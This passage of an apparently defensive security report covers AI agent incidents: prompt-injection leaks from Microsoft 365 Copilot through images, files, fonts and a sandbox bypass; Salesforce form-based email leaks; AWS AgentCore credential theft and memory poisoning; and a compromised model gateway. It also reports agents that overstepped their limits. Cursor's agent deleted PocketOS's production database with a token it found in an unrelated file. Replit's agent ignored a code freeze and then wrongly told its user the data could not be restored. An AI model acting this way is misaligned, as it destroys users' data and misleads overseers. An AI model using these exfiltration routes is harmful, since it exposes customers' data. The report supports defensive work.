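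Under OAuth, an employee or administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the access Drift requests. Salesforce records the approval as a grant and gives Drift an access token to send with each request. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so Drift may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the customer again. This is safer than sharing a password because the customer can limit what a grant covers and cancel it separately. But anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it without a password or a second login step. The grant can also remain in force for months after the employee who approved it has forgotten it.

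The Hacker News reported in August 2025 that hackers had breached Salesloft and stolen both kinds of token. From August 8 to at least August 18, an intruder whom Google tracks as UNC6395 used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts and export data in bulk. Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The intruder also used stolen tokens on August 9 to open a small number of mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift's email feature, according to the security company Wiz.

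According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on August 20, and Salesforce then disabled all its integrations with Salesloft's products. Google cancelled the affected email tokens and disabled the email integration. The Google Threat Intelligence Group advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift and to search those systems for intrusions. A company could follow this advice only if it knew which applications its staff had connected, and replacing the Salesforce token alone would have left the others exposed.

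The failure was at the credential boundary, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Drift needed some access to sales records to do its job, but the thief could use the same access for bulk exports, whether or not Drift was talking to a customer. A grant that let Drift only add new leads and look up single records would have been much less useful to a thief.

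The theft also spread more easily than an attack like EchoLeak, which required the attacker to email each victim and wait for a suitable question. Salesloft held tokens for many customers, so one breach exposed hundreds of customers. Suppliers of other assistants may hold similar collections of tokens, since an assistant becomes more useful as customers connect more mailboxes, file stores and sales systems to it. The Drift theft caused known losses, while the public record for EchoLeak and ForcedLeak contains only demonstrations, which is a good reason for companies to review old OAuth grants before buying another injection detector.

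### ReLeak: the same assistant in 2026

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team behind EchoLeak found them, having moved to Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security. Each attack again began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the attacks.

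One leak closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put private data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, sent the data to the attacker by fetching that address. Another leak used Copilot's newer ability to create documents. The model wrote an address containing the data into a file, and Microsoft's background software contacted the address when it processed the file, so the leak didn't depend on anyone displaying the answer. A check at the action boundary must therefore also cover the files a model writes, because other programs may act on their contents later.

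The remaining leak used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written programs in a sandbox. The sandbox should have blocked all outbound traffic, but the researchers found a way around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation had described this block as part of the design, which makes the leak a serious failure at the environment boundary. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

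Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the image route on November 15, all on its own servers. Cato knows of no abuse, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### Whether vendors now block the whole class

Microsoft's record supports that criticism. In June 2026, six months before ReLeak became public, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another Copilot leak, which used Bing as the relay. The victim had to click a link that pointed to a genuine Microsoft site and contained the attacker's instructions. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned dangerous formatting into plain text, but applied it only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so by then it had already sent the image request. Microsoft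 labelled the flaw critical but scored it at only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

Varonis, a data security company, recommended sanitizing output when it is displayed and reviewing every allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs. The same review would have been sensible after EchoLeak, which used a Teams service in the same way. Yet within ten weeks of the SearchLeak report, Cato found another working leak through Bing.

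Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another way to get data out of Copilot, through fonts. Browsers can load fonts from outside addresses, as they can images, and Microsoft's policy restricted fonts less tightly. The researcher found the gap with Copilot's help. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that combined malicious links with changes to Copilot's stored memory, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported. Microsoft has repaired the individual leaks, and some repairs may be broader than outsiders can tell. But a general block on unapproved requests caused by Copilot's output should have stopped the image and file leaks in ReLeak, so the block either did not exist or did not work when Cato tested the product.

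Salesforce has gone further towards blocking this class of attack. Since September 2025, its agents may produce or call an outside address only if the customer's administrator has approved it, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses from its output by default, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. This protection does not require detecting an injection, but it depends on a list of approved addresses, and ForcedLeak succeeded because such a list was out of date. The security company PromptArmor advises administrators not to approve whole groups of sites where anyone can post, and to forbid images from approved domains unless they need them.

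A list of web addresses also doesn't stop an agent from sending data by email. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, another flaw that let a stranger instruct an agent through a public Salesforce form, this time to email out customer data. A related flaw, ShareLeak, let text from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, trigger the same kind of email from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) gives ShareLeak a severity of 7.5. Microsoft had patched it in January, but Claw Times reported that Capsule found the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving.

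Salesforce announced that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", which sounds like a fix for one case. It also made a broader change, requiring human confirmation by default for actions an agent takes by email. An employee who sees the recipient and text before a message is sent has a fair chance of stopping a leak, though one who approves dozens of messages a day may stop reading them.

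## PocketOS: a production database deleted without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

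The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of persistent storage at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS.

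The agent needed a Railway token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The volume held the production data and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

### The date, the outage and the lost data

Reports disagree on several basic facts, including the date of the deletion. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives April 24, which agrees with Crane's April 25 post saying that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

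The often-repeated figure of 30 hours also comes from Crane's post and is the time between the deletion and the post. When he wrote it, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers could use the software, but recent bookings were missing. Crane spent Saturday helping them rebuild those bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters arrived to collect cars.

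The missing data came back on Sunday, within 30 minutes of Crane contacting Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. PocketOS's customers therefore lacked current records for about two days. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the request.

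Crane and Railway have both said that PocketOS's data is back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the recent months' data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still records significant data loss. Crane's first post supports both accounts, but he wrote it before he and Railway said the data was back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions "a more recent backup", which could leave a small gap in the data from just before the deletion, but neither PocketOS nor Railway has reported one.

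### How Railway got the data back

Railway published its own account on April 28. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also triggered the deletion of the customer's own backups, so they looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

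The dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API, the interface that programs use, deleted them at once. Railway knew about this difference. On April 13, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) deleting the wrong production volume through the same API while trying to fix a storage conflict. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups.

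After the PocketOS case, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the API change directly to the incident.

### Removing one cause at a time

The agent's choice was the immediate cause, and PocketOS would have lost nothing if the agent had reported the mismatch and waited. But nobody can guarantee that a model will always stop and ask. A better model would make such losses rarer but no less severe. A person can also make much the same mistake, as the April 13 case shows.

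A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent found no other. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the creation process made the broadest token the easiest to get. Both are partly right, because the tokens listed in Railway's *Public API* can cover a whole account, a single workspace or one environment of a project, but those created in the dashboard are not limited by type of operation. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But a token for managing production domains would have had to cover the production environment, and 0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, reports that a token limited to one environment can still delete volumes there.

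PocketOS could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer", Crane said in a reply that PC Gamer quotes. The staging environment separated test data from real data but did not confine the agent, which could read a file holding the token and send requests to Railway.

A confirmation step might have prevented the loss, depending on who had to confirm. An agent can type a volume's name, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a reply by text message or email. In this case a developer would probably have refused, since the task did not call for deleting storage. But the customer who lost data on April 13 had intended to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, so he might well have confirmed the deletion.

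Separate backups would have prevented most of the permanent loss, as Railway's offsite copies did, but they would not have stopped the deletion or the disruption that followed. If PocketOS had kept a daily copy elsewhere, it could have started restoring on Friday without waiting for Railway and would have lost at most a day's bookings.

### Why the written rules failed

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor supplied its own. One rule, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to delete cloud storage. A sensible employee would have understood the intention, and the company could have written a broader rule.

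A broader rule would only have made a bad tool call less likely, like the instructions and training used against prompt injection, so it would still not have been a security boundary. A token without permission to delete would have blocked the call. But when dimau asked on Railway's forum in August 2026 for a read-only token to protect a production system (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*), the accepted answer was that none existed and that the agent should be instructed to ask permission first.

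Cursor advertised a stronger protection, guardrails that can stop commands or tool calls that might destroy production systems. The guardrails did not stop this deletion, and Tom's Hardware found no public explanation from Cursor or Anthropic.

Many headlines featured the agent's "confession", its reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the principles it had violated. Live Science cautions that agents can tell users what they seem to want to hear. The reply suggests that the rules were available to the model, but it is weak evidence of why the model produced the deletion request.

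### Why a delay or a separate copy works

When a program asks Railway to delete a volume, Railway now schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the customer can cancel it in the meantime. This protects against mistaken deletions by an agent, a script or an engineer, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging the request correctly. Legitimate users lose little, since few need their data deleted within two days. Requiring a person's approval for only the riskiest actions can add protection, but the delay still helps if that person approves a deletion by mistake.

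Delaying deletion helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a little-used database deleted on a Friday evening could be gone before anyone returned on Monday. The delay must also cover every way of destroying the data. In May 2026, after the repair, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume in the forum thread *Production Data Loss*. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but one that the customer had wiped could not.

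An agent with a database password can also delete the records without deleting the volume. In September, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that tables on an otherwise healthy volume were empty. The cause is unknown. Railway's support bot said the company could not restore the data because the customer had not turned on backups. Customers therefore cannot rely on the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS.

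For this kind of loss, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes and can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its ordinary backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* therefore also recommends regular exports to a separate Railway storage bucket or another provider. A backup needs to be out of reach of any credential that can delete the original. Another provider is therefore safer against an accident like this one, because an account-wide token like PocketOS's could presumably delete the Railway bucket too.

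### Replit and DataTalks.Club

A similar case had occurred nine months earlier on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing the product. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but it did not stop the agent.

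The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own failure. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases was the most important change, because an agent can then make the same mistake on a test copy without touching real records.

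In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev described how Claude Code had deleted the production database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Amazon Web Services (AWS) restored the data within 24 hours, after he upgraded his support plan. Grigorev added backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and settings that block deletion. Chandler notes that none of these precautions changed the agent.

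### The dispute over Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS outage in December 2025. The report cited four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent act without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", The Decoder reported.

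Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, which could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. Quinn (2026), a longtime commentator on AWS, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's description played down the outage, since Cost Explorer had failed for Amazon's entire separate cloud system in mainland China.

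Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, which leaves open whether an AI tool contributed to it.

The two accounts of the December event differ less than the argument suggests, since Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. According to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. Without the internal report, outsiders cannot tell whether Kiro misjudged the task or followed a bad instruction.

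### AI failure or access-control failure

Some security specialists support Amazon's position. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the PocketOS deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". A company using an agent can also fix access controls itself, for example by replacing a token immediately, but it cannot retrain the model.

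Quinn objects that Amazon credits AI when the tools work and blames its engineers when they fail. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note on outages at Amazon's retail business listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors. Amazon answered that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it.

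The phrase "any developer tool" also obscures a difference between ordinary scripts and agents. A script with too much access normally uses only the access its author intended. PocketOS's domain token could have stayed in its file for years without harming the database, because no program that used it was written to delete storage. An agent can look for a credential and find a new use for it while trying to finish a task. Excess permissions that were mostly a risk if a credential was stolen therefore become a risk in everyday work.

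How often this happens is unclear. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That category is broad, and the count does not include how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how often people make comparable errors.

Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that each agent should have its own account, with minimal permissions and a live record of its actions. Kiro was using its operator's permissions, and the PocketOS agent was using a token made for another job. In both cases, a separate account with narrower permissions could have blocked the deletion, as long as the agent could not reach anyone else's credentials.

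## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: default permissions on a cloud agent platform

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS platform on which companies run their own agents. Until some time between late June and late September 2026, its default permissions let each agent's account open other agents' files, so keeping the accounts separate gave little protection. An outsider who manipulated one agent could use its permissions to read other agents' memory, download their code and send instructions to internal agents. Researchers also found an attack in the opposite direction, in which someone with the right cloud permission could take an agent's credentials without sending any input to its model.

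### Small machines and temporary credentials

AgentCore runs each agent in a microVM, a pared-down virtual machine. Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. AgentCore also offers agents a code interpreter and a browser. These tools run in microVMs too, according to *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, a report from BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software.

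An agent in such a machine needs permission to use other AWS services, for example to send text to a model or read a stored file. AWS grants this through a role, a named set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. The role that an agent's machine takes on is called its execution role. The role's policy lists the allowed operations and the resources they can be used on. An asterisk in place of a resource's name means all resources of that kind.

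The agent's software then has to prove that it holds the role. AWS issues it temporary credentials, because anyone with a copy of the code could use a permanent key stored there. The software gets these credentials from a metadata service, which programs inside the machine can query for information about the machine. AWS has used the same method on its ordinary rented servers for years. The drawback is that any program in the machine can request the credentials, and anyone who copies them can act as the agent from another computer until they expire.

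A microVM separates two agents' running programs but not necessarily their data, because AWS stores their memory, packaged code and passwords in other services. An agent's execution role determines which of these it can access.

### Agent God Mode

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave the first detailed warning about the default roles. It studied AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up an agent with a single command. The toolkit created a memory store, an execution role and a repository for the agent's container image (the packaged copy of its code and files). Developers could supply their own role, as AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains, but using the automatic one was less work.

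The automatic role's policy used wildcards instead of naming the agent's own resources. An agent could therefore read and change every memory store in the account, invoke any other agent, and download the image of any agent or unrelated program. It could also run code in any code interpreter. An interpreter can have its own execution role, and code sent to it runs with the interpreter's permissions rather than the agent's. An agent with few permissions could thus use a more privileged interpreter or agent as a confused deputy. Unit 42 called this combination of permissions Agent God Mode.

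To open another agent's memory, an intruder still needed its identifier, which ends in random characters. Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside the agent's image, which the role could download. A hard-to-guess identifier is a poor substitute for a permission check because software has to store the identifier somewhere.

Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had already taken over one agent and examined what the attacker could do next. AWS did not dispute the findings, and its security team told Unit 42 that the automatic roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, and its researcher Ori Hadad published the findings on April 8, 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

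### A company with 20 agents

Suppose a company runs 20 agents in one AWS account, each with its own memory store. A website agent answers customers' questions, and a payroll agent answers employees' questions about their pay. An intruder tricks the website agent into revealing its credentials. If that agent's role allows access only to its own memory store, the intruder can read customers' past conversations with it. If the role allows access to every memory store in the account, the intruder can also read what employees have told the payroll agent.

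The difference grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others. With narrow roles, an intruder can read the payroll memory only by hijacking the payroll agent, so the chance is 1%. With broad roles, hijacking any of the 20 agents is enough, so the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%.

| | Each role covers one memory | Each role covers all 20 |
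|---|---|---|
| Agent-to-memory permissions | 20 | 400 |
| Memories open to an intruder who hijacks one agent | 1 | 20 |
| Yearly chance that the payroll memory is exposed | 1% | 18.2% |
| Expected number of memories exposed in a year | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Real hijackings would not be independent. If the same trick works on all 20 agents and the attacker can reach all 20, narrow roles don't help, because the attacker can empty the memories one at a time. But an outsider can usually send messages to only a few of a company's agents, and narrow roles help protect the memories of the rest. With broad roles, the payroll agent's memory is as exposed as the website agent's.

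### AgentCorruption: starting from a chat message

On October 8, 2026, six months after Unit 42's report, researchers at the security company Zenity published a chain of attacks called AgentCorruption, which demonstrated the step that Unit 42 had assumed. They built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests (Cornelißen, 2026). In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own machine's credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The same request worked when the agent had a shell.

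The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat, whom the agent was supposed to obey within limits, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions in emails or documents would have had nothing to inspect. The action boundary also failed, because the web tool would contact any address, including the metadata service and the researchers' server. Zenity argued that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level", since any tool that can send traffic can reach the credentials. This argument is strong for agents with a shell, which can get around a check in another tool, but a check in the web tool would still help when the agent has no other tools.

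Zenity attacked an agent it had built, so the demonstration does not show how often a well-defended customer service agent would comply. The rest of the attack depended much less on the model, because the default role covered AgentCore resources throughout an AWS region, one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its cloud. The researchers could find other agents through their log names, download their code, invoke internal agents and read users' private conversations. They could also retrieve stored keys and OAuth secrets for outside services, so an intruder might have gone on to systems that AWS does not run, much as the thief with Drift's tokens did.

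They also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory telling each agent to consult a page the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes entries that kept forwarding users' conversations to an outside destination. Such entries stay until someone finds and deletes them, so replacing the stolen credentials, which expire within hours anyway, would leave the attacker's instructions in place.

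Since models read their agents' memory, anyone who can write to that memory can in effect inject prompts. The attacker needs to deceive only the first agent in conversation. After that, a failure at the credential boundary lets the attacker cross the content boundary of other agents, including agents the attacker has never contacted and that may accept no outside messages. Spcnet.it reports no known use of the attack against customers.

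### When a package name becomes a command

AgentCore's code interpreter could also expose credentials through package installation. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes how Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust examined a function that installs software packages in AWS's Python toolkit for AgentCore. The function put the requested package's name in a shell command, so shell syntax in the name could run another command. If the customer had given the interpreter an execution role, that command could collect the role's credentials.

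AWS needed two attempts to fix this. The original function rejected names containing certain characters, but AWS acknowledged in *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) that the list was incomplete. In April 2026, AWS replaced the list with a check of the name's format, but Garcia found that one optional part of the name could still contain almost anything. The version AWS released in July puts the name in quotes so that the shell reads it as text. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in much the same way.

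AWS (2026) recommends that customers who cannot upgrade avoid passing "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. This is a sensible rule for any tool, because text from an untrusted source may have influenced the model's output.

Garcia's commands never left the microVM. "The sandbox held as it is designed to do", the analyst Mitch Ashley told Smith. What a customer could lose depended on the interpreter's role. An interpreter that only performs calculations doesn't need a role, and BeyondTrust recommends creating interpreters and browsers without one wherever possible, so that the machine holds no credentials to steal. The machine that runs the agent itself, however, must have a role.

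The sandbox's network limits were weaker. In an earlier report, Unit 42 found that code in the interpreter could get data out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS request eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner, so a program can send data to that owner by putting it in the name. BeyondTrust reported a similar bypass, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, according to Spcnet.it. AWS documented this behaviour instead of changing it. Customers who read the documentation can plan around the gap, but those who chose the sandbox to stop all outbound traffic still need another way to do so.

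### Reaching the agent through the cloud account

All these attacks began with something a model read or wrote. BeyondTrust also examined what a person can do from the control plane, and found that someone with a single permission could obtain an AgentCore agent's credentials.

The InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand permission lets its holder run shell commands inside an existing agent's machine. The commands run with full administrative rights alongside the agent's software. Like any other program on the machine, they can read the execution role's credentials from the metadata service. The model never receives the request, so its training and any filters on its conversations can't stop the commands.

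AWS offers this as a feature, and a developer may have good reason to look inside a faulty agent's machine. But the permission can give far more access than it appears to. Suppose the booking company for dentists hires a contractor to debug its help-desk agent and denies the contractor access to the customer database. If the agent's role can read that database, the contractor can take the agent's credentials and read it too. An intruder who steals the contractor's password can do the same.

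Many people may hold the permission without knowing it. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes it, and so does any policy that uses a wildcard (an asterisk) to grant all AgentCore operations. AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who does not need to run commands directly. The method also fails against agents that a customer has set to authorize callers with signed web tokens instead of AWS permissions.

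BeyondTrust also describes how someone who can create agents and assign roles to them can start a new agent with a more powerful role than their own and then collect that role's credentials. This second route requires more permissions than the first, but the attacker can choose the role and doesn't need an existing agent. An administrator reviewing the account therefore has to check who can assign each role as well as who can run commands.

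Customers may have trouble noticing either route. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records who created an agent but not who ran a command in it. Customers can turn on additional records that show who ran a command and when, but not the command itself. For agents, AWS automatically keeps the text of commands in a separate log. For code interpreters, the customer has to set up such a log, and for browsers, AWS records only general information about each session. Someone investigating a leak could easily look in CloudTrail, find nothing and draw the wrong conclusion.

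In March 2026, the security company XM Cyber described other cloud permissions that let their holder alter agents or disable guardrails, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. These are failures at the supply boundary. A test of how well the dentists' agent resists hostile tickets would miss a change to its standing instructions, because the altered text comes from the same place as the company's own instructions.

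Software that builds agents can create similar openings. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) concerns AgentCore's newer command-line tool, which can import an existing agent by writing Python code for it. The tool copied an instruction field into the code without properly marking where the text ended, so another user of the same AWS account could put code in that field and have the tool write it into the imported agent's program.

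Google's agent platform had a comparable problem. Researchers reported in July 2026 that a single edit permission, granted for work on one agent, could put other agents at risk in the same project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's cloud resources. On both platforms, creating two separate agents was not enough to isolate them. A company also had to check how far the permissions extended, and might have had to put the sensitive agent in a separate project or account.

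### What AWS has changed

Zenity told AWS about the exposed credentials on December 25, 2025, and about the broad role on January 12, 2026. According to Cornelißen's timeline, AWS made its first change on February 14, when it began launching all newly deployed agents with a stricter version of the metadata service. A program must now get a session token through a different kind of request before it can ask for credentials. Many simple web tools cannot make that request, so a single chat message is less likely to extract credentials.

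The change offers little protection against an agent with a shell, or against a person who can run commands on the agent's machine. BeyondTrust obtained credentials in demonstrations that used the stricter procedure, and its sample log dates from May 2026. AWS could not simply remove the metadata service, because the agent's own software needs the credentials to work.

In April, AWS closed Zenity's first report as "informative". Zenity checked the default role again on June 22 and found its permissions unchanged. By September 29, more than five months after AWS received Zenity's report on the role, AWS had narrowed the permissions considerably. The role could no longer invoke other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's password store. Zenity does not know exactly when AWS made the change.

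This was the more valuable fix because it limits the damage whether the credentials leak through a chat, a package name or a contractor's command. Customers who set up agents earlier should still inspect their roles, since a new default may not change roles already in use. Companies that used the starter toolkit should do the same. AWS now directs them to the newer command-line tool, but switching tools doesn't by itself delete an old role.

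On December 1, 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented a new strategy for agents. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reports that governance, observability and security are a key focus. Customers will be able to judge the strategy better by the permissions in the next automatically created role than by the presentation.

### Who is responsible for a default

According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS is responsible for the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for "security in the cloud". Under this division, AWS has to isolate each customer's microVMs from other customers' microVMs, while the customer has to decide what its own agents may do. None of the findings about default roles involved one customer gaining access to another's account.

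There are good reasons for the division. Only the customer knows whether its website agent should be able to call its billing agent. A starter kit with very narrow permissions would also fail often, and frustrated developers might respond by granting every permission. Cornelißen reports that an AWS spokesperson described Zenity's findings as "expected and documented behavior". That is a fair description of the metadata service, which works the same way on AWS's other machines. BeyondTrust also accepts part of this argument, noting that a thief can do only what the role already allows.

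Critics respond by pointing to what developers do with defaults. SecureW2 regards the automatic role as a failure of authorization design. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* argues that organizations that missed the warning when they deployed their agents are exposed in production. AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit* criticises AWS for answering Unit 42's findings with a change to its documentation. It is unclear how many companies put the default role into production, but this could easily happen when a prototype works, a manager wants it released, and nobody revisits a role that has caused no errors. Similarly, Railway's broadest token was the easiest to create, and PocketOS had one.

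Some of the critics have a commercial interest. Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore 23 days before it sent AWS its first report, and BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks sell related products. That is a reason to be wary of a name like God Mode, but it casts little doubt on the findings about the role, because AWS confirmed that the permissions were too broad for production.

The critics have the better argument about the execution role. The toolkit created an agent's memory store, image repository and execution role in the same run, so it had the names it needed to limit the role to those resources. Customers who wanted their agents to cooperate could then have added permissions for particular agents. AWS later narrowed the default, which suggests that this was practical all along. A narrower default would also have been consistent with AWS's own advice. *Your AI agent's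 system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes guidance from AWS and the security training organization SANS to deny every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

Even with a better default, customers still have to manage permissions themselves. BeyondTrust suggests blocking the command permission across the organization except for an approved list of people and programs. It also warns that customers often add permissions to the roles AWS creates for them. A role that starts out narrow can gain permissions with every new feature, and anyone who obtains the agent's credentials can use them.

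## LiteLLM: two compromised releases of a model gateway

A company that carefully restricts its agents' permissions can still lose its credentials through a package it downloads. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that companies use to connect their programs to language models. In March, they used a stolen publishing token to upload two versions. In October, an intruder took over the release pipeline that LiteLLM had rebuilt because of the March attack. The pipeline then built, signed and published a malicious version as if it were an ordinary update.

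### What a model gateway holds

Each model provider has its own request format, keys and bills. A company that uses several providers can put a model gateway between them and its own programs. Programs send requests to the gateway in one standard format. The gateway checks whether the program may use the requested model, translates the request, attaches the provider's key and returns the answer. LiteLLM is a gateway that offers more than 100 models through OpenAI's request format. Developers can run it as a server for a company or include it as a library in a program.

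A gateway can improve security because only it needs the providers' keys. Each program gets a separate gateway key, which an administrator can limit or cancel. But, as NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* emphasizes, an intruder who controls the gateway can take the keys for every provider at once. The gateway also reads every prompt and answer, because it has to translate them. Its logs can be sensitive too. On March 18, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring data when a customer used certain custom filters.

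An attacker could take over some LiteLLM gateways without tampering with a release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz researchers of roughly 3,000 gateways on the public internet. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key, which is the administrator's credential for the gateway, or required no key. The researchers also found a flaw that let a logged-in attacker run code with full rights on the gateway's machine.

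### March: from a security scanner to two malicious releases

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run in build pipelines to look for known security flaws. On March 19, the hacking group TeamPCP used an automated project account to publish a version of Trivy that stole credentials, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub.

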